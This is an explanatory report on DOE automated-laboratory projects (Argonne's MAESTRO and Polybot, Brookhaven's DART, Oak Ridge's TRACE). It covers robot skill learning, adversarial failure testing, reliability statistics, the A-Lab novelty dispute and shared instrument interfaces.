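Learning from failures gets slower as the robot gets better. A robot that caps 90% of vials correctly produces about 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time produces about one. The better robot would need around 50,000 attempts to produce 50 failures, which would take 139 days of nonstop work at one attempt every four minutes. Laboratories that pooled their records could collect those failures sooner, which is a good reason to have more than one proving ground.

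### What can go wrong

The success labels may be wrong. The Argonne paper *Towards a modular architecture for science factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misaligned robot arm that drops a sample but reports that it completed the transfer. If the training software counts that drop as a success, the next version may learn to repeat it.

Bad labels can make a worse robot look better. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of vials, and the camera catches 80% of those failures because most of the caps are visibly crooked. The logged success rate is 92%. The new version fails on 12% of vials, but its caps look straight and leak, so the camera catches only 30% of the failures and the logged success rate rises to 96.4%. The engineers would release the new version, and further training would favor caps that look right. Tipping and weighing the vials would expose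 the problem, but this takes longer, so a team might do it only for a random sample.

Wrong labels can also lead to wrong scientific conclusions. If a vial leaks, the software that picks the next recipe may attribute the poor result to the recipe instead of the leak. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of AI in science, warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. It also describes robust recovery from faults in automated laboratories as "still immature."

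Retraining a robot on a new task can make it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network usually stores all its skills in the same set of numbers, so adjusting them for one task can disrupt another. For example, a robot trained only on screw caps for a month might start to fumble snap-on caps. Engineers usually mix old examples into each round of training and retest every old skill before release. They can also keep a separate model for each skill, but then practice with one kind of cap doesn't help with another.

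A robot's improvement may hold only on the bench where it trained, and this is the hardest problem to notice. After thousands of attempts in one spot, the robot may rely on the rack always being to the left of a blue bottle, or on its particular gripper pulling slightly to the right. Its success rate on that bench is real but may not carry over to a laboratory where these details differ. Self-driving laboratories already have a similar weakness. They can be "brittle and overly tuned for one particular application," according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025).

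### Telling real improvement from familiarity

A robot that caps 90% of vials correctly in its first month and 98% in its sixth may not have learned anything. A technician might have replaced a worn gripper, or the staff might have started lining up the vials more neatly. Engineers can check by keeping an unchanged copy of the robot's first software version and alternating it with the latest one on the same day, with the same vials. If both versions now succeed 98% of the time, the improvement came from the equipment or the people.

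If only the latest version does well, the engineers should change the surroundings. These invented results show how two robots could look identical until then:

| Where the test takes place | First version | Robot that learned the bench | Robot that learned to cap vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training bench | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Same bench, with the camera moved and unfamiliar vials | 70% | 71% | 90% |
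| A laboratory that supplied no training data | 60% | 58% | 85% |

The test in another laboratory works only if the model was not trained on that laboratory's data. If the MAESTRO proving grounds all send their records to one shared model, the team would have to withhold the records of at least one until it had made the comparison.

A robot may also fail at first in a new laboratory but still benefit from what it learned elsewhere. Engineers can measure this benefit by counting the demonstrations it needs there. If the first version needs 50 to reach a 95% success rate with an unfamiliar instrument and the latest version needs only 10, the experience has saved 40 demonstrations. They would want to repeat the test on several instruments, since a single instrument might happen to resemble the training bench.

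Tests of single skills can miss mistakes in how the robot links them. For example, if a vial's cap has fallen on the floor, the robot shouldn't go on to shake the vial. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, tests whether a robot chooses a suitable next action after seeing what happened. According to *Labference*, another benchmark called LabDex covers tasks from single skills to whole workflows, and records both whether the robot succeeded and how many of the skills it completed.

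### MADSci, Argonne's laboratory software

A robot system needs a record of its attempts before it can learn from them. Argonne's MADSci (Modular Autonomous Discovery for Science), which replaces an earlier Argonne system, can already keep part of that record. *MADSci* (Lewis, Ginsburg and colleagues, March 2026) describes it as an open-source toolkit for running automated laboratories in any field.

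In MADSci, every instrument or robot has a *node*, a small program that accepts standard requests such as "perform this action" or "report your status." A *workcell* is a group of nodes together with the places and supplies they use. A *workflow* is a list of steps, each specifying a node, an action and any settings. Separate programs called *managers* handle the schedule, the samples, the data and so on.

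A common biology job shows how the parts fit together. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a piece of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it with enzymes. Vescovi and colleagues automated it on the earlier system. In MADSci, the same workflow would go roughly like this:

1. A biologist starts the experiment. The Experiment Manager opens a record that will link all the steps, samples and data.
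2. The Workcell Manager reads the first step, which is to move a plastic plate from a stack to the liquid-handling robot. It looks up both positions, checks that the arm is free, and sends the command to the arm's node.
3. The liquid-handling robot mixes the DNA and enzymes in the plate. The Resource Manager, which tracks samples and supplies, can record what is now in the plate and how much enzyme is left.
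4. The arm takes the plate to a machine that seals it and then to one that heats and cools it to copy the DNA.
5. Another machine peels off the seal, and a camera photographs the plate. The Data Manager stores the photograph.
6. The arm leaves the plate at a pickup point. Throughout the job, the nodes and managers have been sending entries to the Event Manager's central log.

The workflow refers to places by name, such as "sealer," and MADSci looks up the position when it runs the step. If a technician moves the sealer, someone has to update its position, but the workflow can stay the same. A step can also use the result of an earlier one. For example, the amount of DNA measured in a sample could determine how much liquid to add.

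The 2023 system could not run workflow steps at the same time. MADSci's scheduler chooses steps based on which machines, locations and supplies are available, so one plate could go to the sealer while another is still heating.

MADSci's log would be a good start for a system like MAESTRO, but a robot would need more data to learn. The log might show that an arm took 12 seconds to move a plate. To improve the movement, the training software would also need the camera images and force readings from those 12 seconds, plus a reliable label for the outcome. Lewis and colleagues describe MADSci's design but report no experiments with it, so readers can't tell from their paper how often it fails.

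### Instruments on movable carts

The Rapid Prototyping Lab has also tried to make its equipment easy to rearrange. Vescovi and colleagues put instruments on standard carts, each 75 centimeters square and just over a meter tall. Each cart has lockable wheels, a computer, a power supply and an overhead camera. In one arrangement, eight carts surrounded a robot arm that slid along a two-meter rail.

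To add an instrument, a person rolls its cart into place, fixes it there with pins and plugs it in. Printed markers on the cart let a camera check that the right instruments are present. Vescovi and colleagues wanted small tractor robots to eventually move the carts, but in 2023 people still moved them by hand.

Carts like these would make some of the tests for familiarity quick and easy. For example, engineers could swap two carts and check whether the robot still managed its task.

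Vescovi and colleagues also got a workflow for measuring how a treatment affects bacterial growth working in the Rapid Prototyping Lab, then ran it in another Argonne laboratory with a different arm and a different liquid-handling robot. They had to change only the names of the machines in the workflow.

This transfer was easier than the kind MAESTRO needs. The workflow specified what each machine should do, and engineers had already written the software that controlled how to do it. By then they had connected 15 kinds of instruments. Some came with convenient programming tools, while others used the manufacturer's own communication system and took much more effort to connect. A learned skill would also have to carry over the movements, such as how hard to grip a plate.

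### RoSA: learning from scientists at work

Another Argonne project, RoSA (Robot Scientific Assistant for Accelerating Experimental Workflows), focuses on scientists' movements. Researchers will first put sensors on their colleagues and record them as they prepare and carry out laboratory procedures, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Researchers to Develop Learning-Based Robots as Step Toward a Scientific Assistant*, a press release from May 2026. They will then use the recordings to train models that let robots imitate the experts.

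The team will also sort common tasks by difficulty and the precision they require, and match each to a type of robot. A robot fixed to a bench might suit a task that needs great accuracy in one place, while a humanoid robot could walk between instruments. The team will test the robots in a virtual laboratory.

Recording scientists directly lets them work almost normally, but these recordings are harder to learn from than recordings of someone steering a robot, which include the exact commands the robot received. A robot with a two-fingered gripper can't simply copy a hand with five fingers and a good sense of touch, so engineers have to work out which robot movements would have the same effect on the vial.

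Nicola Ferrier, a senior computer scientist at Argonne, said in the release that the team hoped to show a fivefold improvement in efficiency within a year, or by about May 2027. Argonne didn't explain how it would measure efficiency. If it means speed, a robot that took 100 seconds to cap a vial, for example, would take 20, still twice as long as a scientist who does it in 10. If it means the time scientists spend on the task, an hour of supervision would fall to 12 minutes, even if the robot were no faster. The result will be much more informative if the team also reports how often the robots succeed.

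ASCR funds both RoSA and MAESTRO. Neither DOE nor Argonne has said that the two projects will share recordings or skills, though it would make sense for them to. Argonne does expect RoSA's methods to help OPAL, a project with other laboratories in which AI will design proteins and dexterous humanoid robots will make and test them, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*.

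### Results from Argonne's automated laboratories

In 2025, two teams published detailed results from Polybot, an Argonne system that makes thin films of electrically conductive plastics. These films could be used in flexible electronics or medical sensors.

In *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a film that conducted well and had few gaps. The software could vary seven settings, including the additive, the temperature and the coating speed, which allowed 933,120 recipes. Polybot tried 75 of them, or about one in 12,000. The first 30 were spread across the whole range, and its algorithm chose the next 45.

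The algorithm ranked the untested recipes by how much they might improve conductivity and went down the list until it accepted one. It was more likely to accept a recipe with better predicted coverage, so it often skipped a promising recipe that would probably leave gaps in the film.

Polybot needed about 15 minutes to make and measure each film. Measurements of these films vary a lot, so Polybot made each recipe two to four times and used statistical checks to discard invalid readings. At that rate, the 75 recipes would take between 38 and 75 hours, including repeats.

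The researchers then used one of the best recipes to make a larger film of 100 square centimeters. Its average conductivity was more than 4,500 siemens per centimeter, among the highest for this material, though copper conducts over 100 times better. They rinsed the larger film with solvent two extra times, so its conductivity may not be due entirely to the recipe that Polybot found.

In the other Polybot project, people changed the plan partway through. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a plastic that carries both electrons and ions. Polybot made the plastic into transistors and tested them. The process had four settings, which could be combined in 4,320 ways. After 21 starting recipes, the algorithm improved the results for 12 trials and then stalled.

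A program that the researchers call an AI advisor detected the stall. It compared several prediction methods, suggested switching to one that works better with more data, and showed which settings mattered most. The scientists made the switch and narrowed the range of settings. About 20 trials later, Polybot reached its best result, which was about 30% above the original method's best and 2.5 times that of films made with the standard technique. When the researchers continued with the original method for comparison, the results kept getting worse. The whole study took 64 trials.

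The advisor did well, but this was a single search involving one material, and the scientists made the final decisions. Polybot's software also learned how to make a better film, whereas MAESTRO's robots are supposed to get better at the physical work of making one.

One laboratory at Argonne prepares and tests battery molecules without exposing them to air. It can generate data at 500 times the scale of traditional research, according to a talk abstract from the Materials Research Society (2025). People still have to choose the problem, fix the machines and interpret the results, so discovery isn't 500 times faster.

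Dai and colleagues explain when the scientists changed the search, but they don't report in their main text how often someone had to step in to free a stuck sample or refill a bottle. The longest color-matching run needed no help, but that was a simple task. Vescovi and colleagues cite other groups' materials experiments, which had error rates between one in 50 and one in 500 samples. At Polybot's pace of about 100 samples a day, those rates would mean between two errors a day and one every five days.

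## DART at Brookhaven: testing when robotic autonomy can be trusted

Before a laboratory borrows a robot skill from a project like MAESTRO, it needs to know when the skill is likely to fail. Brookhaven's DART project is about finding those failures. The Department of Energy describes its role among the four projects as stress-testing robot capabilities and checking whether they transfer reliably. The team will develop:

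- "adversarial digital counterparts," which are presumably digital twins for finding conditions that make a robot fail
- a "verified failure atlas," or catalog of confirmed failures
- ways for robots to learn from several kinds of sensor data, such as images and touch
- ways to transfer knowledge of a task from one type of robot to another

DART will check whether the robot completed its movement and whether the physical and scientific results meet the experiment's needs.

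DOE has not named the project's leader or partners, or explained its methods. Carlos Soto leads Brookhaven's work on embodied AI, according to the laboratory's *Embodied AI at Brookhaven Lab* (2025). Brookhaven also has a new Scientific Embodied Agents Lab, which was recruiting a robotics researcher through a job advertisement titled *Postdoc*. Either Soto or the new lab could plausibly contribute to DART, but DOE hasn't said so.

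### Searching for failures in simulation

In an ordinary simulation test, engineers give the robot typical conditions and count how often it succeeds. In an adversarial test, software looks for conditions that make it fail. The loop resembles Argonne's color matching, except that the software varies the working conditions instead of a recipe. For a robot that puts vials in a rack, a typical search would go like this:

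1. **Set the limits.** Engineers list what can vary in a real laboratory, such as the lighting, the camera angle and the wear on the gripper, and set a realistic range for each.
2. **Score an attempt.** The simulator runs the skill under one set of conditions and calculates how close the robot came to failing.
3. **Look for something worse.** The software changes the conditions that brought the robot closest to failure and tries again.
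4. **Simplify the failure.** Once the robot fails, the software returns the conditions to normal one at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. **Try it for real.** Engineers recreate those conditions around a physical robot.

The score makes the search much faster than guessing. Suppose a vial can be up to 2 millimeters off center and still fit into its slot. If e(x) is the robot's error in millimeters under conditions x, the safety margin is

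m(x) = 2 − e(x)

and the software searches for conditions that make m(x) negative. In this invented example, two problems are harmless separately but cause a failure together:

| Conditions | Error | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Glare from a window | 1.7 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Worn gripper | 1.4 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Glare and worn gripper | 2.3 mm | −0.3 mm |

If each problem independently affects 5% of attempts, both occur together in one attempt in 400. A team that ran 300 random attempts would have a 47% chance of never seeing the combination. An adversarial search would find it sooner. The score shows that glare alone uses up most of the margin, so the software would then try glare with other problems.

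The search doesn't show how often the robot will fail in normal use. A robot that fails once in 400 ordinary attempts could fail every time if tested only in glare with a worn gripper. Engineers still need random trials under normal conditions to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

The simulator may also be wrong. If it makes glass too slippery, the software will find many dropped vials that a real robot wouldn't drop. If it leaves out static electricity, the software will never find that a fine powder sticks to the side of the vial. Trying the simulated failures on a real robot exposes the false ones but not the missing ones, so engineers also have to add failures that people notice in daily work.

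### What a failure atlas would need to contain

DOE has not published a format for the atlas or defined "verified." The word most likely means that someone has reproduced the failure on real equipment. A useful entry would need roughly the following information, here for the invented vial failure:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill and software version | Place vial in rack, version 3.2 |
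| Equipment | Arm and camera models; gripper pads after six months of use |
| Conditions | Direct sunlight on the rack and worn gripper pads |
| Physical result | Vial hit the rim, tipped and lost a third of its contents |
| Result in the robot's log | Success |
| Evidence | 8 failures in 10 real attempts; none in 10 with the blind closed |
| Scientific effect | Too little sample to measure; nearby vials possibly contaminated |
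| Remedy | New gripper pads; no failures in 300 later attempts |

The ten attempts with the blind closed show that the sunlight contributed to the failure. Without them, a bent rack would have remained a possible explanation. The log entry also matters because a failure recorded as a success can put a bad measurement into the data.

Another laboratory could check the atlas before installing the skill and decide to keep the rack away from the window. But a missing entry for, say, frozen samples could mean either that the skill handles them well or that nobody has tried them. The atlas would be much more useful if it also recorded the tests that robots passed, because otherwise the most thoroughly tested robot might look like the worst one.

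Entries would also go out of date whenever engineers retrained a robot, so the engineers would have to rerun the relevant tests.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The calculation for Argonne's 387 commands also works for shorter experiments. With 50 independent steps, each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them work is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, or 61%

If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance of completing all 50 without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of ten therefore reduces the share of ruined experiments from about four in ten to about one in 20.

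The robot could get nearly the same benefit by catching its mistakes. Suppose each step still fails 1% of the time, but a sensor detects nine out of ten failures and the robot tries the step once more. A step now fails for good only if the sensor misses the failure or the second attempt also fails:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

The chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 61% to about 95%. This works for a vial that the gripper failed to pick up, but not for one it dropped on the floor.

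Most self-driving laboratories lack this protection. Their robots usually handle objects without detecting or correcting errors as they happen, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*.

Engineers also need enough trials to know how reliable a step is. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

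(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials of a step, the engineers can be fairly confident that its failure rate is no more than about 1%. But if each step has a 1% failure rate, a 50-step experiment has only a 61% chance of success. To be as confident that the rate is no more than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 clean trials of each step. A single failure would raise that number to about 4,700.

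These formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Three hundred attempts with the same vial on the same afternoon show how well the robot handles that vial, but they provide very little evidence about a different one. Varying the conditions makes the trials slower and the record less impressive, but the results better predict how the robot will perform in use.

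### Why a completed motion is not a valid experiment

A robot could place a vial upright in the correct slot of an instrument without spilling anything, even though the pipette that filled the vial still had some of the previous sample in it. The camera would confirm the vial's position, and the log would record a success. The instrument would then accurately measure a contaminated mixture, and the software would attribute the result to the recipe it had requested.

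A labeling mistake is even harder to notice. If the labels on two vials are swapped, both samples may be pure and both measurements accurate, but each result is recorded under the wrong recipe. Measuring the vials again gives the same wrong answer. If one sample performed unusually well, the software may then spend the night exploring recipes similar to the other sample's.

A robot that only checks its own movements can't find either problem, but chemists have ordinary ways to do so. They can put a vial of pure solvent through the same steps, and anything besides solvent that appears in the measurement must be contamination. They can include a sample with a known result to check the instrument. Scanning a barcode at every transfer catches some mix-ups, but to catch a label that was wrong from the start, they need to test the contents. These checks take time and space. If one vial in ten is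 a control, the laboratory can test 10% fewer new recipes.

A system's success rate also depends on how much of the process researchers check. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for a robot, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The final version's instructions for the first four loaded without error every time, according to R&D World, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two of the five. Requiring the chemistry to be right as well could lower that number further.

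### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, is the best-known case of robots doing the physical work while people disagreed about the science. It mixes powders, heats them in furnaces and uses X-rays to identify what it has made. According to Chemistry World, its developers reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that A-Lab had run for 17 days, performed 21 experiments a day, and made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%. With some human help, the total rose to 43. The paper's abstract, which QxMD reproduces, describes the 41 as "novel compounds."

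The developers had chosen most of the targets from a database of materials that computers predict to be stable. They counted a target as new if a standard database of known crystals did not include it. A-Lab's software used powder X-ray diffraction to check whether the lab had made the target. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that can help identify the material. The software adjusted a model of the expected crystal until the model's calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

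Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the analysis on social media soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller study. The two groups' paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. The groups were impressed by the robots and by the software's choice of recipes, but they objected to how the developers had identified the products.

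They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the developers had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product by weight. They found at least one problem with 35 of them:

- For 24, a known material with its atoms in a more random arrangement was a likely explanation.
- For 18, the match between the model and the data was too poor to identify the product.
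- For 8, the developers had fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted.
- For 3, the identification was correct, but other scientists had already reported the compound.

The most interesting problem is the random arrangement of atoms. In one target, Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms are supposed to alternate in a fixed pattern. That pattern should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the data showed none. The data closely matched a material in which the two metals are mixed at random, which chemists have studied for years.

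The X-ray test could hardly have settled the question for some other targets. Tin and antimony atoms, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so an ordered compound and a random mixture can produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that five of the lead compounds were probably materials from the 1980s, related to a yellow pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that their own fits could be improved. But their main argument did not depend on exact fits. If a known material explains the data as well as a new one does, the data are not evidence of a discovery. A-Lab's analysis mostly tested whether the target could explain the pattern, and did not adequately test whether known materials could.

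The developers eventually corrected the paper, as news reports noted in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction system, "not necessarily new to science." That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "novel compounds" in the original abstract, though they acknowledged that the wording was open to misinterpretation.

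They also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, then reanalyzed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed A-Lab's conclusion for 36 and found the X-ray data alone inconclusive for the other four. Other scientists reviewed the new analysis. If the removed compound is also excluded from the list of targets, the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

These 36 are not the same 36 that the critics examined, and the correction does not endorse the critics' view that most of the identifications were wrong. It supports the claim that A-Lab can often make a compound its software has selected, but not the claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials in 17 days.

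A system like DART could have tested this part of A-Lab before its first run. Engineers could have given the software X-ray patterns from known random mixtures and counted how often it reported an ordered compound. They could also have included patterns too ambiguous to settle the question and checked whether the software reported that. Neither test would have needed a robot, and speeding up the robot without them would only have produced doubtful results more quickly.

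*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that by June 2026, A-Lab was running overnight with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes further experiments. The lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely. People still set the research direction and maintain the machines.

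Checking the results could easily become the slowest step. If a chemist needed an hour to examine each sample properly, the original 21 a day would take nearly three full-time chemists. The chemists could instead check a random selection, plus every result that the laboratory planned to announce as a discovery.

### Brookhaven's overnight robot test

Brookhaven already has some experience with flexible robots at the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), a user facility that produces intense X-rays. Visiting scientists use one of its experimental stations, called beamlines, to study how atoms are arranged in materials such as those in batteries. They may bring hundreds of samples of different shapes, and some sample changes require them to stop the experiment and open the shielded room.

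In *Robotic integration for end-stations at scientific user facilities*, Fernando, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that could take over this work. The robot had a small arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera. They attached five sample holders to a table at various heights and angles, without giving the robot their positions. Each holder had a printed marker similar to a QR code, and a base that settled into the same position every time.

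The software chose a sample, and the arm moved to where the camera could see the holders. The camera found the right marker and calculated the holder's position and angle. The arm then approached it squarely, gripped it and carried it to a fixed mount. After a mock measurement, the arm put the sample back and the software chose another.

The robot did this overnight, completing 195 sample manipulations in eight hours without an error, or about one every two and a half minutes. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate of no more than about 1.5%. At that rate, the robot would complete 50 manipulations in a row only 47% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but one night's run is too short to show that.

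The rule is also a little too optimistic here because the trials were not independent. The robot repeatedly handled the same five holders, so the test covered far fewer than 195 distinct situations. It could easily have missed a problem that affects one in 20 types of holder.

For comparison, robots that handle protein crystals at X-ray facilities routinely reach 99.96% reliability, or one failure in 2,500 attempts, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* A team would need about 7,500 trials without a failure to show that a new robot was at least as good. Crystal robots have the advantage of a very standardized job. One NSLS-II beamline used them to mount almost 13,000 samples in four months.

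The overnight test evaluated the robot's movements rather than the science. A simulated detector produced noise instead of X-ray data, and the software chose the next sample partly at random. The system checked the robot's grip by how far the gripper closed, and counted a release as successful if the gripper opened. These choices were sensible for a first test, but the system could not have detected that two samples were in each other's holders.

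Brookhaven National Laboratory describes its planned robots as using "learning processes rather than preprogrammed steps." The robot in this test instead followed 12 programmed stages, with the camera supplying the sample's location. This programming may be one reason it was so dependable.

### What carries over to another setting

The NSLS-II experiment gives some evidence that the robot's ability transfers between positions on a table. The robot could find a holder after someone moved it, as long as the camera could see the marker and the gripper had room to approach. In a separate test with a fixed camera, failures occurred mainly when the holder was more than 65 centimeters away, where the robot succeeded in only two of four grasps. Four attempts are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but they show roughly the distance at which failures become more common.

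According to Fernando and colleagues, engineers would only need to change some settings to use the system for the same pick-and-place job with a different sample shape or at a different beamline. For a job with different stages, they would have to rewrite part of the program. The team's earlier work suggests that installing the robot at a beamline could take less than two hours of staff time, whereas such work once took days.

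The robot also relied on markers to locate objects. The team tried general-purpose AI models that don't need markers, but the results weren't consistent enough, so a visiting scientist's unmarked sample would have needed a special holder. DART's robots may have to cope with less preparation if their skills are to work in laboratories whose equipment wasn't designed around the robots.

Using several sensors could help. A camera may miss a clear glass vial, for example, but a force sensor can detect when the gripper touches it. The robot could use the camera to get close and the force sensor to finish the movement. Engineers can test whether it uses both by covering the camera or switching off the force sensor. If the robot's performance doesn't change, it has probably learned to ignore the disabled sensor and won't be able to rely on it when the other one fails.

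Moving a skill to a different type of robot is harder, for the same reason that a gripper can't directly copy a scientist's hand. A simple arm and a humanoid can share knowledge about the task, such as keeping the vial upright, not squeezing the glass too hard, and no longer turning the cap when the resistance rises. Another approach is to train one model on data from many robots, in the hope that it learns what their successful attempts have in common.

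Some differences will remain. The humanoid's camera may be in its head, so that its hand blocks the view of the vial, and its fingers may bend, while the gripper's are rigid. A fair test would therefore use the same vials, definition of success and contamination checks for both robots.

Brookhaven may be able to try this with humanoids. One of DOE's December 2025 awards went to a Brookhaven project called "Generalizing Scientific Acceleration with Humanoid Robots as Embodied AI," led by principal investigator Shinjae Yoo, according to the DOE Office of Science. DOE lists no amount or description for the award. An intern at the laboratory has also trained humanoid robots in simulation as part of the Genesis Mission, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Brookhaven Lab Intern Develops AI for Plant Digital Twins*.

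Humanoids could operate equipment made for human hands, but they have more joints to control than a simple arm, and they can fall over. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks they are exciting but not ready for general use, according to Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026). Even an unreliable humanoid could be useful to DART, since testing it would show which parts of a skill depend on the robot that learned it.

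More trials can't make up for having too few laboratories in a test of whether a skill transfers between them. If a skill works in all four laboratories tested, the 95% upper bound on the share of laboratories where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, and even that assumes the four were a random sample of all the laboratories that might use it. A thousand trials in each would give a very good estimate of its performance in those four but would hardly improve the prediction for a fifth.

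DART probably can't afford to test its skills in dozens of laboratories. It could choose a few that differ as much as possible, and publish its tests so that other laboratories can repeat them on their own equipment.

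## TRACE at Oak Ridge: connecting robots and instruments through common interfaces

A laboratory in another state can repeat one of DART's tests only if its own machines can carry out the same instructions. TRACE, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) leads, is meant to make that practical. According to the Department of Energy, the project will build on INTERSECT, Oak Ridge's in-house system for automated laboratories. The goal is for a laboratory to be able to adopt a method from elsewhere "without rebuilding the complete software stack." The team plans to develop:

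- "typed capability contracts," which are probably precise, machine-readable descriptions of what each machine can do
- reusable sensorimotor skills, in which a robot's sensors guide its movements
- provenance records that cover an experiment from beginning to end
- safety tests, and "mixed-fidelity" tests, which presumably combine simulated and real equipment
- evaluations that other laboratories can rerun independently

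DOE has not named the project's leader or partners. Rob Moore directs INTERSECT, according to ORNL, but it isn't clear whether Moore will also run TRACE.

Oak Ridge operates more than a dozen self-driving laboratories. For one of them, the Autonomous Chemistry Laboratory, electricians ran network lines to over ten pieces of equipment and set up a charging station for a mobile robot. Pipefitters connected up to eight gas streams.

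### Why a shared interface saves work

Instruments from different manufacturers rarely accept the same commands. One furnace may use short text messages sent over a cable, while another uses web requests. Engineers solve this by writing an adapter, a small program that translates between the laboratory's software and the device.

If m software systems all need to control the same n devices, engineers who connect them one pair at a time may have to write m × n adapters. With a shared interface, each system and each device needs only one adapter, so the total is about m + n.

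If five laboratories with different software want to use the same 20 kinds of instrument, connecting each laboratory's software directly to each kind of instrument would take 100 adapters. Connecting them through a shared interface would take 25. Adding another kind of instrument would take five more adapters without the shared interface and one with it.

A single laboratory gains much less from a shared interface. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting AI agents to instruments, gives the example of A-Lab, whose software controls 28 devices of 16 types through hand-coded adapters. If one adapter serves each type, A-Lab needed 16. A shared interface would have required 17, including one for A-Lab's own software. Four laboratories with the same equipment but different software would need 64 adapters without a shared interface and 20 with one. No laboratory has much reason to build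 a shared interface for itself, which is a good argument for DOE to pay for one.

The count doesn't reflect that some adapters are harder to build than others. A shared interface can also hide an instrument's best features. For example, a standard "heat" command might set a single temperature on a furnace that can heat three zones separately. A scientist who needed the three zones would have to use the manufacturer's own commands.

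The SiLA 2 standard already gives instruments from different manufacturers a common way to communicate, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), so Oak Ridge's TRACE will have to work alongside interfaces that some laboratories use.

### How INTERSECT works

Oak Ridge started INTERSECT in October 2021 with four science projects and three that built shared tools. ORNL's *The INTERSECT Federated Architecture for the Scientific Laboratory of the Future* describes version 1.0 of the design, which has three parts: a set of patterns that describe common kinds of experiment, a plan for joining separate systems, and a catalog of *microservices*. A microservice is a small program that does one job, such as controlling a microscope or storing files, and exchanges messages with other programs.

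Brim, Drane and colleagues, in *A Microservices Architecture Toolkit for Interconnected Science Ecosystems*, describe three ways for these programs to communicate:

- **Command.** A program asks a microservice to do something, and the microservice immediately replies "OK" or "ERROR."
- **Request and reply.** A program asks for information and waits for the answer.
- **Event or status.** A microservice announces a change, such as the end of a scan, to any program that is listening.

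An "OK" means only that the microservice has accepted the command. A furnace could still fail to heat, so the software has to wait for a later status message before moving on to the next step.

Every microservice has a contract that lists its functions and the data types and values each function accepts. If two programs follow the same contract, a scientist can switch between them without rewriting the experiment. Argonne's MADSci similarly gives its instruments standard commands.

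Brim and colleagues demonstrated the system by registering three of Oak Ridge's user facilities: its supercomputing center, a nanoscience center with electron microscopes, and a neutron source. The software built a correct directory of the facilities' equipment. But the whole demonstration ran on one workstation and used no real microscope or neutron instrument.

### An invented contract for heating a sample

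DOE has not published any of TRACE's contracts. The invented example below shows what one might contain for a small laboratory furnace:

| Part of the contract | "Heat sample" command |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Sample number; temperature in °C; time in minutes; gas |
| Permitted values | 25 to 900 °C; 1 to 600 minutes; argon or nitrogen |
| Preconditions | Sample in the furnace, door closed, gas flowing |
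| Expected result | Temperature within 5 °C of the target for the whole time; a temperature log |
| Errors | Value out of range; door open; no sample; no gas; target not reached |

The contract is "typed" because it specifies the kind of data each input must be. The temperature must be a number, for instance, so the word "hot" would be invalid.

Suppose an AI agent finds a recipe that calls for 1,100 kelvin and fails to convert it to degrees Celsius.

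1. The agent asks the furnace to heat sample 412 to 1,100 °C for 120 minutes in argon.
2. The interface software compares the request with the contract. The temperature is above 900 °C, so the software returns an "out of range" error. It has sent nothing to the furnace, which stays cold.
3. The agent converts the temperature correctly, to 827 °C, and tries again. All the values are now valid.
4. The software reads the furnace's sensors, finds that the door is open and refuses again.
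5. A robot closes the door. The agent repeats the request, and the furnace starts to heat.

The software caught the unit error only because 1,100 °C was too high for the furnace. If the recipe had called for 700 kelvin (427 °C) and the agent had requested 700 °C, the software would have accepted the request and the sample would have been 273 degrees too hot. The agent could also have responded to the first refusal by lowering the temperature to 900 °C, the highest permitted value. The software would have accepted that too, although it was 73 degrees too hot.

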